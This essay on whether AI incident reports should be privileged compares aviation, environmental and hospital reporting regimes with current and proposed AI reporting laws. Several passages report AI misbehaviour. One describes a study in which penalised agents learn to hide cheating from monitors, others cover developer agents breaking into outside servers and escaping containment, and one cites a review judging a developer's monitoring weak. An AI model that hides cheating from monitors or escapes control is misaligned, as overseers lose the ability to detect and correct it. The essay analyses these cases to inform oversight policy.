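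The board found that the probable cause was that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Its managers could review video of operators at work but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The board criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments.

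The inquiry offers less support for the idea that witnesses speak freely to a public board. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been watching the car's display and had not used her phone before the crash, an account the NTSB published in May 2018. Police then obtained records showing that the phone had been streaming a television programme. Nobody can say whether a promise of confidentiality would have changed her answer, but without one she had a reason not to admit using the phone.

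In March 2019, eight months before the board reached its conclusions, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, which left little chance for discovery. Without the NTSB, the public might have learned far less about Uber's part in the death, although publishing the company's failures did not oblige anyone to prosecute it.

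### Borrowed experts, slow reports and published facts

The NTSB cannot understand every aircraft or self-driving system without help from the people who built it. In a 2000 report that Rosa quotes, RAND researchers found "insufficient in-house expertise" at the agency and warned that parties facing huge losses might try to bias an investigation. The manufacturer's engineers may test the wreckage while the victims' experts have no access to it. In an Oklahoma lawsuit over a jet crash, the plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer and the NTSB were "in cahoots". The judge rejected this argument and let the manufacturer withhold its exchanges with investigators until the NTSB had reported.

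The NTSB has some defences. It chairs the groups, writes the analysis and can expel a party, as it did with Tesla in April 2018 for releasing information about a fatal crash before investigators had checked it. An air crash also involves companies with opposing interests, so an engine maker has good reason to challenge an airline's excuse. An AI incident may involve only one company that understands the model. Hugging Face could have checked OpenAI's account of the break-in to Hugging Face's servers, but not OpenAI's account of the training. Several proposals would create an AI review board. Any such board would need its own staff with the skill and computing power to examine a model, or it would be as dependent on the developer as METR was.

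The NTSB is also slow, and its backlog can delay lawsuits while the parties wait for data or wreckage. After the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in October 2015 with 33 people aboard, the NTSB told the ship's operator not to give the families' lawyers material from the open investigation. The judge objected that an executive agency was trying to tell a court how to run its cases. The NTSB relented and allowed disclosure under a protective order. The families settled months before the NTSB published its final report in December 2017.

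AI developers replace models much faster than airlines replace aircraft, and OpenAI had shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face attack by the end of July. A report two years later could still explain why managers had ignored warnings, but it might come too late to fix the next model. Early publication would help. The NTSB, for example, can issue preliminary reports and urgent recommendations, and HSSIB can publish interim findings.

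Barring a board's conclusions from court does little to prevent lawsuits. An official warned in 1930 that if the government gave lawyers the causes of crashes, its staff would "do nothing but appear in civil actions from now until doomsday". The NTSB now limits its employees to factual testimony, usually given outside the courtroom, but claimants' lawyers can still search the public docket for witnesses and evidence. This access is mostly a benefit, because the lawyers could demand much of the same evidence through discovery, and the docket saves an injured person some of the cost.

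Excluding an entire investigation from court can make litigation expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a federal judge excluded the official investigations from depositions and trial. Coast Guard investigators and their colleagues had already heard more than 80 witnesses and experts in public, but the litigation still required over 500 days of depositions and more than 100 expert reports. Wealthy companies and governments could pay for this, but a family suing an AI developer probably could not.

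An engineer has more to fear from the published interview than from the board's opinion. Even if a judge excluded the transcript, the supplier's lawyer could use it to prepare questions, and the employer could read it. HSSIB, a public body, keeps interviews confidential and still publishes the causes. The same approach would give the engineer more protection than section 1154(b) does, and would give the public more information than the Air Force's safety boards do.

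## Does protection lead to more reporting and safer practice?

England's safe space, the Air Force's promises to witnesses and the US hospital statute all depend on the prediction that people will find and report more mistakes, and cause fewer accidents, if the law protects them when they look for mistakes. Simple arithmetic shows when a company should behave this way. Researchers have tested parts of the prediction in aviation, pollution control and medicine, with mixed results.

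### When a company would rather not know

In the invented case, a developer's coding agent deleted a medical supplier's orders after an engineer ignored an alert. The developer could investigate deeply enough to learn why its staff had stopped trusting the monitor. Suppose this would cost $2 million and save $10 million in future losses. The supplier is suing, and losing the case would cost the developer $30 million. The developer has a 20% chance of losing without an investigation, and a 60% chance if the supplier obtains a candid report.

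The report therefore adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the developer's expected liability. Investigating is worth 10 − 2 − 12 = −4, so a developer that thinks only about money will not investigate. If a privilege keeps the report from the supplier, the investigation is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

The result changes if the alert, the log entry and the engineer's message that night already show most of what went wrong. Suppose the chance of losing is 0.55 on these original records alone. The report then adds only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 to the expected loss, and the developer should investigate with or without a privilege.

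| | Records reveal little | Records reveal most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing without the report | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Chance of losing if the supplier has the report | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected liability the report adds | 12 | 1.5 |
| Value of investigating, unprotected | −4 | 6.5 |
| Value of investigating, report privileged | 8 | 8 |

With these figures, a privilege changes the decision only if the report would raise the chance of losing by more than 8 ÷ 30, or about 27 percentage points. Good logging therefore weakens the case for a privilege. Very large claims strengthen it, because if losing cost 300 instead of 30, even the small increase in the right-hand column would add 15 to expected liability, and the developer would again prefer not to investigate.

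A privilege can also do harm if it covers too much. Suppose it hides the original records as well as the report, cutting the chance of losing from 0.55 to 0.2 and expected liability from 16.5 to 6. A better monitor, costing 12, would have prevented the accident. When the supplier could see the records, the liability avoided was enough to justify buying the monitor, but now the monitor costs twice as much as the liability it would avoid.

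The model leaves out the possibility that customers or regulators may insist on an investigation, and that a report can clear a company as well as implicate it. It also treats the developer as one person. A privilege that saves the developer 12 does not help an engineer who expects the developer to dismiss them for what they say.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) works out a fuller version for companies that must search for pollution before they can fix it. Its example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which discovered through a costly review that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to the paper, it would never have found by itself.

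They show that ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little, for two reasons. First, a company that investigates may find harm that is too expensive to fix, and is then more likely to pay a fine for it. This is the same problem as the −4 in the simple model. Second, a company that doesn't investigate has a good chance of escaping a fine, so finding and fixing the harm is worth less to the company than to the public. A privilege could solve both problems in their model, but only if the regulator also raised fines to make up for the violations it would now miss.

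Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer to leave the documents open and charge more to companies that have not investigated. A regulator can rarely observe how hard a company looked, but it knows how it caught the company. Suppose it catches 30% of harms at companies that have investigated, and finds a revealing internal document in 70% of those cases. At other companies it catches 15% and finds a document in 20% of cases. The regulator could then charge one and a third times the harm when it finds a document and eight times the harm when it does not:

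- a company that investigated expects to pay 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm;
- a company that did not expects to pay 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm.

Investigating no longer makes the company worse off. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculations only work if it is one and a third times the harm.) An AI regulator could similarly impose a much larger penalty for an ignored alert if the developer had no review of it on file. An eightfold fine may exceed what the law allows, and companies could write token reviews to qualify for the discount. But the idea shows that regulators can stop punishing companies for investigating without keeping the findings secret.

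*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) addresses a different problem. It shows that penalties can encourage concealment, but its model describes an AI agent in training, not a company or its employees. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches cheating, training favours concealed over open cheating whenever the drop in the chance of detection exceeds the share of the reward that hiding itself uses up. For example, if the monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, training favours concealment as long as hiding uses up less than half the reward.

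Hochberg's result matters more for what investigators should check after an AI incident, because if a monitor stops flagging problems after a fix, the model may only have learned to avoid the monitor. The result is not evidence about how engineers respond to lawsuits. Hochberg recommends that developers report to an independent body on incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of the outcome.

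### NASA's offer to pilots

Aviation has the longest record of protected reporting. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

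The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can punish them, set up a reporting programme in April 1975. It failed, and Eisenbraun (1980) explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organisations opposed it, partly because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. A year after the launch, the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots.

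NASA removed the reporter's name, usually aiming to do so within 72 hours, and mailed the slip with their name back to them as proof of filing. If someone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, not just the reporter. But NASA sent reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it got its evidence elsewhere.

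Pilots responded quickly. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. A later paper, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. The starting figure looks low, since the first quarter's pace would have produced nearly 6,000 in a year, but the increase was large either way. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million.

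These numbers show that people will file many reports of their own mistakes under the right terms, but not which term matters most. After the earlier programme failed, the FAA changed who received the reports and won over the pilots' organisations by offering both immunity and anonymity. Any of these changes could explain why the later programme succeeded.

A dispute in 1979 provides a partial test of whether reporting depends on immunity. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he wanted to end what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency thought it hindered enforcement. Pilots' groups predicted disaster, and one association's president called the plan "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance". Bond compromised, and the FAA now describes the immunity as limited. Reporting kept growing for decades afterwards. The system therefore did not need to excuse everyone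 involved in an incident, but it has never operated without some immunity for reporters.

Counts of reports are also a poor measure of safety. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and a rising total could mean more danger, more flights or more candour. A falling total is just as hard to interpret. The charter aviation safety group ACSF describes a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The group suggests safer flying and the end of winter weather as reasons, but acknowledges that people may have been reporting less.

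Better evidence comes from what people did with the reports. By 1979, NASA's alerts had led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet, and had prompted corrections to obsolete charts. NASA says it has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and that its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from doing anything unrelated to flying at critical moments. It concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

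A similar system for AI would suit OpenAI's alert of 27 June much better than the attack on Hugging Face in July, because NASA's protections do not cover accidents. AI developers may also lack a reason that pilots have for reporting. *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay, is by a pilot who once strayed into restricted airspace and reported it. In a reply, a reader named Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a violation without a report, whereas the public learned of recent AI containment failures only when developers disclosed them. This slightly overstates the difference, since Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Still, a company that does not expect anyone to find out has little reason to report in exchange for immunity.

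### What US states learned from protecting environmental audits

The experience of US states in the 1990s is a closer comparison for AI developers than NASA's, because the states tried privilege and immunity for companies. Their laws dealt with environmental audits, which are a company's own checks on whether it is obeying pollution law. By about 1998, more than 20 states had passed laws that made these audits privileged, even against regulators, or that waived penalties for violations companies found and disclosed, or both.

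The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws and offered a narrower deal. If a company found a violation through its own audits, disclosed it promptly and fixed it, the EPA would drop the punitive part of the fine but could still recover whatever the company had gained by breaking the law. The offer did not cover repeat violations or serious harm.

In 1997 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which advises state lawmakers, set out to measure whether the state laws worked. Its interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 factories in states with an audit law, states with only a policy of leniency, and states with neither. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results:

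| Share of factories | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit (auditing factories only) | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The differences in auditing were not statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% thought it had made no difference to their audits. About 90% of factories rated checking compliance and finding violations before an inspector did as very important reasons to audit. The laws had not reassured some factories. Among those that did not audit even though their state had an audit law, 47% cited the worry that a regulator might get the report and use it against them.

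Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which paid for the survey but did not design or run it. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and managers who neglect audits may be less willing to discuss them. The survey also did not distinguish privilege from immunity. It asked whether factories conducted audits but not how candid the audits were, so it could have missed a law that made audits franker without making them more common. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that companies will not look for problems unless the law keeps their findings confidential.

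Leniency may lead to more disclosure when combined with a threat of inspection. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties to any that audited themselves and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve of them, more than half, disclosed violations. That share is well above the roughly 28% in the survey, although the EPA had no comparison group.

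The kind of violation companies disclose matters as much as how often they disclose. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures of reporting or record-keeping made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of the others. The disclosed cases would also have drawn smaller fines before any discount. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify local authorities about batteries at 229 sites.

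Some of these paperwork failures may have been important, since firefighters need to know where a building stores acid. And because the EPA's policy excluded serious harm, it was bound to attract smaller cases. But an agency that measured its success by counting disclosures would have badly overestimated how much pollution it had prevented. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it treated hundreds of reports about late paperwork as a success while developers didn't report agents that had escaped.

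Privilege has more support in studies that measure pollution itself. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They compared changes in states that adopted each type of law with changes elsewhere, allowing for fixed differences between states and industries. In one version of their model, privilege reduced emissions by 15.7% and complete immunity raised them by 11.7%. In another, privilege reduced emissions by 8.1% a year and complete immunity raised them by 4.5% a year. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution, but an apparent benefit from limited immunity in the 2008 draft disappeared.

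Their explanation is that privilege encourages companies to look for problems, while complete immunity also removes much of the reason to avoid causing them. This fits the simple model, in which a protection does harm once it reduces liability for the accident itself. The state privileges also had useful limits. They generally did not cover information that the law required a company to report elsewhere, and a company typically lost the privilege if it failed to fix the violation diligently.

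The estimates deserve some caution. Of the 26 states with either protection, 20 had both, so the two effects can be separated only by using the other six states and differences in timing. For a state that adopted both, the estimated effects nearly cancel out. The emissions data also came from the factories' own reports, and government inspections fell in states with privilege. Less pollution would produce that pattern, but so might less complete reporting by factories that expected fewer inspections. The supposed mechanism is more auditing, which the legislatures' survey did not find. However, Guerrero and Innes mention other research in which leniency generally made companies more likely to disclose violations.

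Audits may not even improve compliance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied factories in Michigan, a state with both privilege and immunity, in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*. They found no significant long-run effect of auditing on whether a factory obeyed the law. Factories with poor records were also less likely to audit. If AI developers behave the same way, a voluntary protected track would mostly attract the careful ones.

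### Hospitals that opened their records or their doors

Unlike the audit laws, a Florida constitutional amendment reduced protection. Voters approved it in November 2004, giving patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, many of which hospitals had been able to keep confidential. If privilege makes staff more candid, reporting should have declined after the amendment.

Other legal changes could also have changed how hospitals and doctors behaved, which weakens the experiment. On the same day, voters limited lawyers' fees in malpractice cases and barred doctors with repeated malpractice findings from practising. The legislature had capped some malpractice damages a year earlier. The most direct evidence of lost candour is still the remark to federal inspectors about Florida hospitals holding back reports. It came from a single organisation with an interest in protection and included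 no numbers.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system voluntarily began investigating injuries promptly, telling patients what it found, and offering an apology and compensation when its care was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) compared the system's malpractice claims before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and liability costs fell by more than half.

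Openness therefore did not bring the surge in lawsuits that many hospital lawyers feared. But Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. They also counted claims, not injuries, so they could not say whether patients were safer. The hospital also kept its legal protections, because Michigan law still shielded its doctors' internal reviews. The programme is best read as evidence that an organisation can tell injured people what happened, and pay them, without ruining itself. In terms of the simple model, it reduced the penalty for being found out rather than the chance of being found out.

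Organisations can also learn from lawsuits about problems their staff never reported. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed hospital staff across the United States and interviewed 35 people responsible for managing risk or improving safety. They told her that lawsuits had revealed errors their hospitals did not know about, especially wrong diagnoses and treatments whose effects appeared only after the patient had gone home. Pretrial discovery brought out details that internal reviews had missed. Hospitals looked for patterns in the claims against them to find departments and procedures with problems, and used closed cases to train staff.

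Schwartz's interviewees described their own practices, and she did not measure whether patients came to less harm. Lawsuits are also a slow source of information, and an incomplete one because most injured patients never sue. But internal reporting has large gaps too. The federal inspectors found that hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm to Medicare patients. Almost all the hospitals in Schwartz's research had some legal protection for their internal reviews, which suggests that hospitals can keep their analysis privileged and still learn from lawsuits, so long as claimants can get the underlying facts.

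AI developers have a similar blind spot. Their monitors can record what a model wrote but not what the user did afterward. The Raine family's lawsuit linked a death at home to months of conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not have done from its logs alone. Other claims may reveal patterns of harm that no engineer could have seen. If a protected track made such cases impossible to bring by hiding the original records along with the analysis, developers would lose some of the information the track was supposed to provide.

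## What AI incident laws and proposals now keep confidential

AI developers have much less protection for an incident report than US hospitals have for a root-cause analysis. By December 2026, California and the EU required developers to report some incidents to the government, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws keep many reports from the public but do little to stop regulators from using them to impose penalties or injured people from using them in lawsuits.

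### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general, not the office, enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

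This does not fully separate learning from liability, because officials can share the reports. Under the text the California Legislature enacted, the attorney general or the office can send them to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list does not include the risk that sharing reports will lead developers and their staff to disclose less in the future.

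The exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports, reports from employees, and the summaries that large developers must send the state about catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so a journalist cannot get these documents from the state. The law's text, as published by the law firm Sidley, also calls for a confidential channel for the summaries. But in the invented case of the ignored alert, the medical supplier could still ask the developer for the developer's copy of an incident report. If the report repeated the engineer's admission, nothing in SB 53 would keep it out of court.

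The developer in that case might not have to report the incident. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas this agent deleted orders. The break-in at Hugging Face also caused no known injuries, so California may have required a report only if the agents' conduct met the separate test for deceiving their developer.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March. The law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Few developers will understand the cause of an incident that quickly, so the first report will probably contain little analysis worth protecting. It is harder to predict what they will say when officials ask for more.

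Reports will go to the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, a new office there will administer the Act and enforce some parts of it, while the attorney general enforces others. Developers will therefore report to a body that can act against them, much as pilots did when the FAA tried to run its own reporting programme in 1975. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the legislature's aims as more transparency and "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Lawyers also argue about care and foreseeability in negligence cases. The Act appears to add no privilege against discovery.

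### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties to report incidents for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

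High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Until they have told the authorities, they also may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for root-cause analysis because a developer can destroy evidence by repairing or retraining a model. However, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

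Officials who receive information under the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential material, but this duty does not make the information privileged. The Commission can use what it learns to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A revised product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, will also strengthen claimants' access to evidence. For products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case.

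### How the US protects cyber incident reports

Congress gave companies much better terms in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act creates a duty for companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's regulations determine which companies the duty covers and when it begins.

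| Law | Who receives the report, and when | Public-records requests | Discovery in a lawsuit | Use for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Exempt | No bar | No bar |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | At least trade secrets are exempt, under general state law | Apparently no bar | Apparently no bar |
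| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, without undue delay | EU access rules, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations | No special privilege; national courts decide | No bar |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | National authority, within 2 to 15 days | National access rules, subject to the Act's confidentiality duty | No special privilege; national courts decide | No bar |
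| CIRCIA | CISA, within 72 hours | Exempt | Barred for the report and records made solely to prepare it | Barred for most regulatory action |

Under CIRCIA, nobody can obtain a report through discovery or use it as evidence, and a company does not waive any privilege by sending a report to CISA. Federal, state and local regulators may not take action against a company using information they got only from its report, unless they accept reports to CISA as meeting their own reporting rules. Nobody can sue a company merely for reporting.

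A company that does not report loses much of this protection. CISA can subpoena the company and then pass what it learns to regulators or prosecutors, who may use the information. This combination of protection and subpoena power gives companies a reason to report even if they doubt that CISA would otherwise find out about the incident. AI incident laws contain nothing similar.

CIRCIA protects a notification better than it protects an investigation. The discovery bar covers the report and any record created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. Hospitals have spent years in court over similar wording. An AI developer's incident ticket would not qualify if on-call staff also used it to contain an agent, nor would a root-cause analysis that managers also used to repair a monitor. Claimants can still obtain original records, as they should, but they can also obtain most of the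 analysis that a protected track would be meant to encourage.

CIRCIA could also protect the victim of an AI incident better than the developer. If CISA's rules covered the medical supplier in the invented case, a claimant could not obtain the supplier's report to CISA, but the developer's report to a state about the same incident would have no such protection. There may be a good reason to treat them differently, since the developer caused the intrusion that harmed the supplier, but the developer is also the one that can explain why the agent got out.

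### Reporting bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill separates out part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. The invented developer would therefore have to report if its model was large enough.

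Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But state attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer's lawyer would have to assume that several of these attorneys general would read the company's reports.

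The reporting section does not exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests or bar their discovery in lawsuits. The government could still try to withhold an incident report under the general exemption for confidential business information. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

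U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* relies on voluntary reports instead. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could report suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST would review each report, identify causes in the system, its deployment or its operation, and add suitable cases to a public database. An event could count as an incident if it materially increased a danger, even if no harm followed.

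Information shared this way would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and sharing it would not waive a privilege. A company could therefore show NIST a lawyer's analysis without making it available to claimants. But the bill's data-sharing provisions do not create a new privilege, so documents already open to discovery would remain so. NIST would have to anonymize "those affected" in the database unless they agreed to be named. It is unclear whether that phrase includes the developer as well as the people harmed. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, which could correct mistakes but would also let the company press for a milder account.

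Both bills mainly protect information. Neither set of reporting rules bars an employer from acting on an engineer's admission of a mistake.

### Review boards without the power to blame

Senator Ed Markey's September bill addresses who controls an investigation. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, with no more than three from the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses about AI-led hacks that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, and could also study near misses and gaps in regulation.

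An Australian breach shows why Markey does not want to rely on companies to come forward. In June, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal used by the government agency Services Australia, but the company did not learn of it until August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI did not tell him until 10 September, when it emailed a general government inbox. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have begun to run until August.

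Markey's board would work separately from enforcement and "without assigning legal fault or liability". This limits what the board may conclude, much as the NTSB's role does, but that wording alone would not stop a claimant from using the board's findings or a witness's testimony. To prevent that, Congress would need to bar the use of the findings and make the testimony privileged. Without either protection, a subpoenaed engineer could still have good reasons to say as little as possible.

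A second proposal followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported it during a series of technology outages. Bipartisan support may improve its chances, but the history of the government's last cyber board suggests that any successor would need a secure legal basis as well as confidentiality.

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board through a 2021 executive order. Its members were government officials and private security experts, and it had no power to compel evidence. Even so, it found in 2024 that avoidable errors by Microsoft had helped hackers linked to China read US officials' email. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, so the case doesn't show what a voluntary review could learn from an unwilling company.

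In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security had already asked Congress to make the board permanent. At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said the board "should be a critical line in our defenses". Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for giving the board subpoena power because companies may have a profit motive to protect information. The Washington Times (2024) reported that another witness disagreed. It also noted that conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid when experts move between government and security companies.

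Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of DHS's advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. A department's promise of confidentiality means little if the department can abruptly end the investigation. Markey's proposal for a statutory board whose members serve fixed terms would make that harder.

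### Sharing arrangements outside federal law

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, hosts a proposal for an industry-run Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The CircleID essay by the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes SAFE as built around participating organisations and focused mainly on security incidents. Governments and standards bodies could join only as "non-controlling observers". Some findings might eventually become public if safety considerations allow.

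Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no public intermediary like NASA. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and identify specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether to publish. He argues that people outside the exchange also build AI systems and will otherwise repeat mistakes that members already understand.

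SAFE would protect information among its members, but a private organisation cannot create a legal privilege by agreement. A court could order a member to hand over a report despite SAFE's rules, and sharing a lawyer's advice with other companies might waive the privilege that already covers it. An industry group also cannot grant immunity from a regulator's fine. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer developers instead, Accascina answered that it would at least create a common record where none existed.

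Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already exempts some companies from certain rules while they test AI products under its supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework proposed by Michelle Sipics, of the Aspen Policy Academy, for investigating failures in that programme. Officials, developers and outside experts would look for root causes, and companies would pledge to publish the findings.

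Utah's exemptions protect companies, while the pledge would make information public. This is nearly the opposite of the hospital statute, and it may suit small tests better because a company benefits before it has to admit a failure. But a pledge is less effective after a serious accident, when the company may prefer to leave the programme. The state's exemptions also do not generally prevent an injured person from suing.

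Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are more concerned with incidents that nobody reports. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not easily compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations and individuals, and reports from the public. They also recommend an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

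Their main recommendations do not include a privilege or an immunity. Reports from the public could reveal harms that a developer missed or concealed, and a company could not withhold those reports. But outsiders can rarely explain the causes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents by September 2023. It drew on media coverage, which seldom includes a company's logs or the reasons for its decisions.

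### Showing more to a reviewer than to the public

Developers can also let an outside reviewer read material that they withhold from everyone else. METR did such a review in October 2026, published as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

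Some of the examples METR saw did not appear in the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could therefore learn of METR's view without seeing the examples. This improves on a report that only the company has checked, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot examine. The arrangement also depends on the developer's consent and gives no legal protection, so a court or an attorney general could still demand the withheld examples unless an existing privilege covered them.

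The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a version of this from the largest developers. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it access to unredacted records and to staff. The public would get a redacted report, and the developer would have to explain what it had removed. The Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General could ask for the full version. Any attorney general who had opted in could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Auditors would also have to disclose any serious limits on their access, so readers would know when a developer had kept a subject out of the review.

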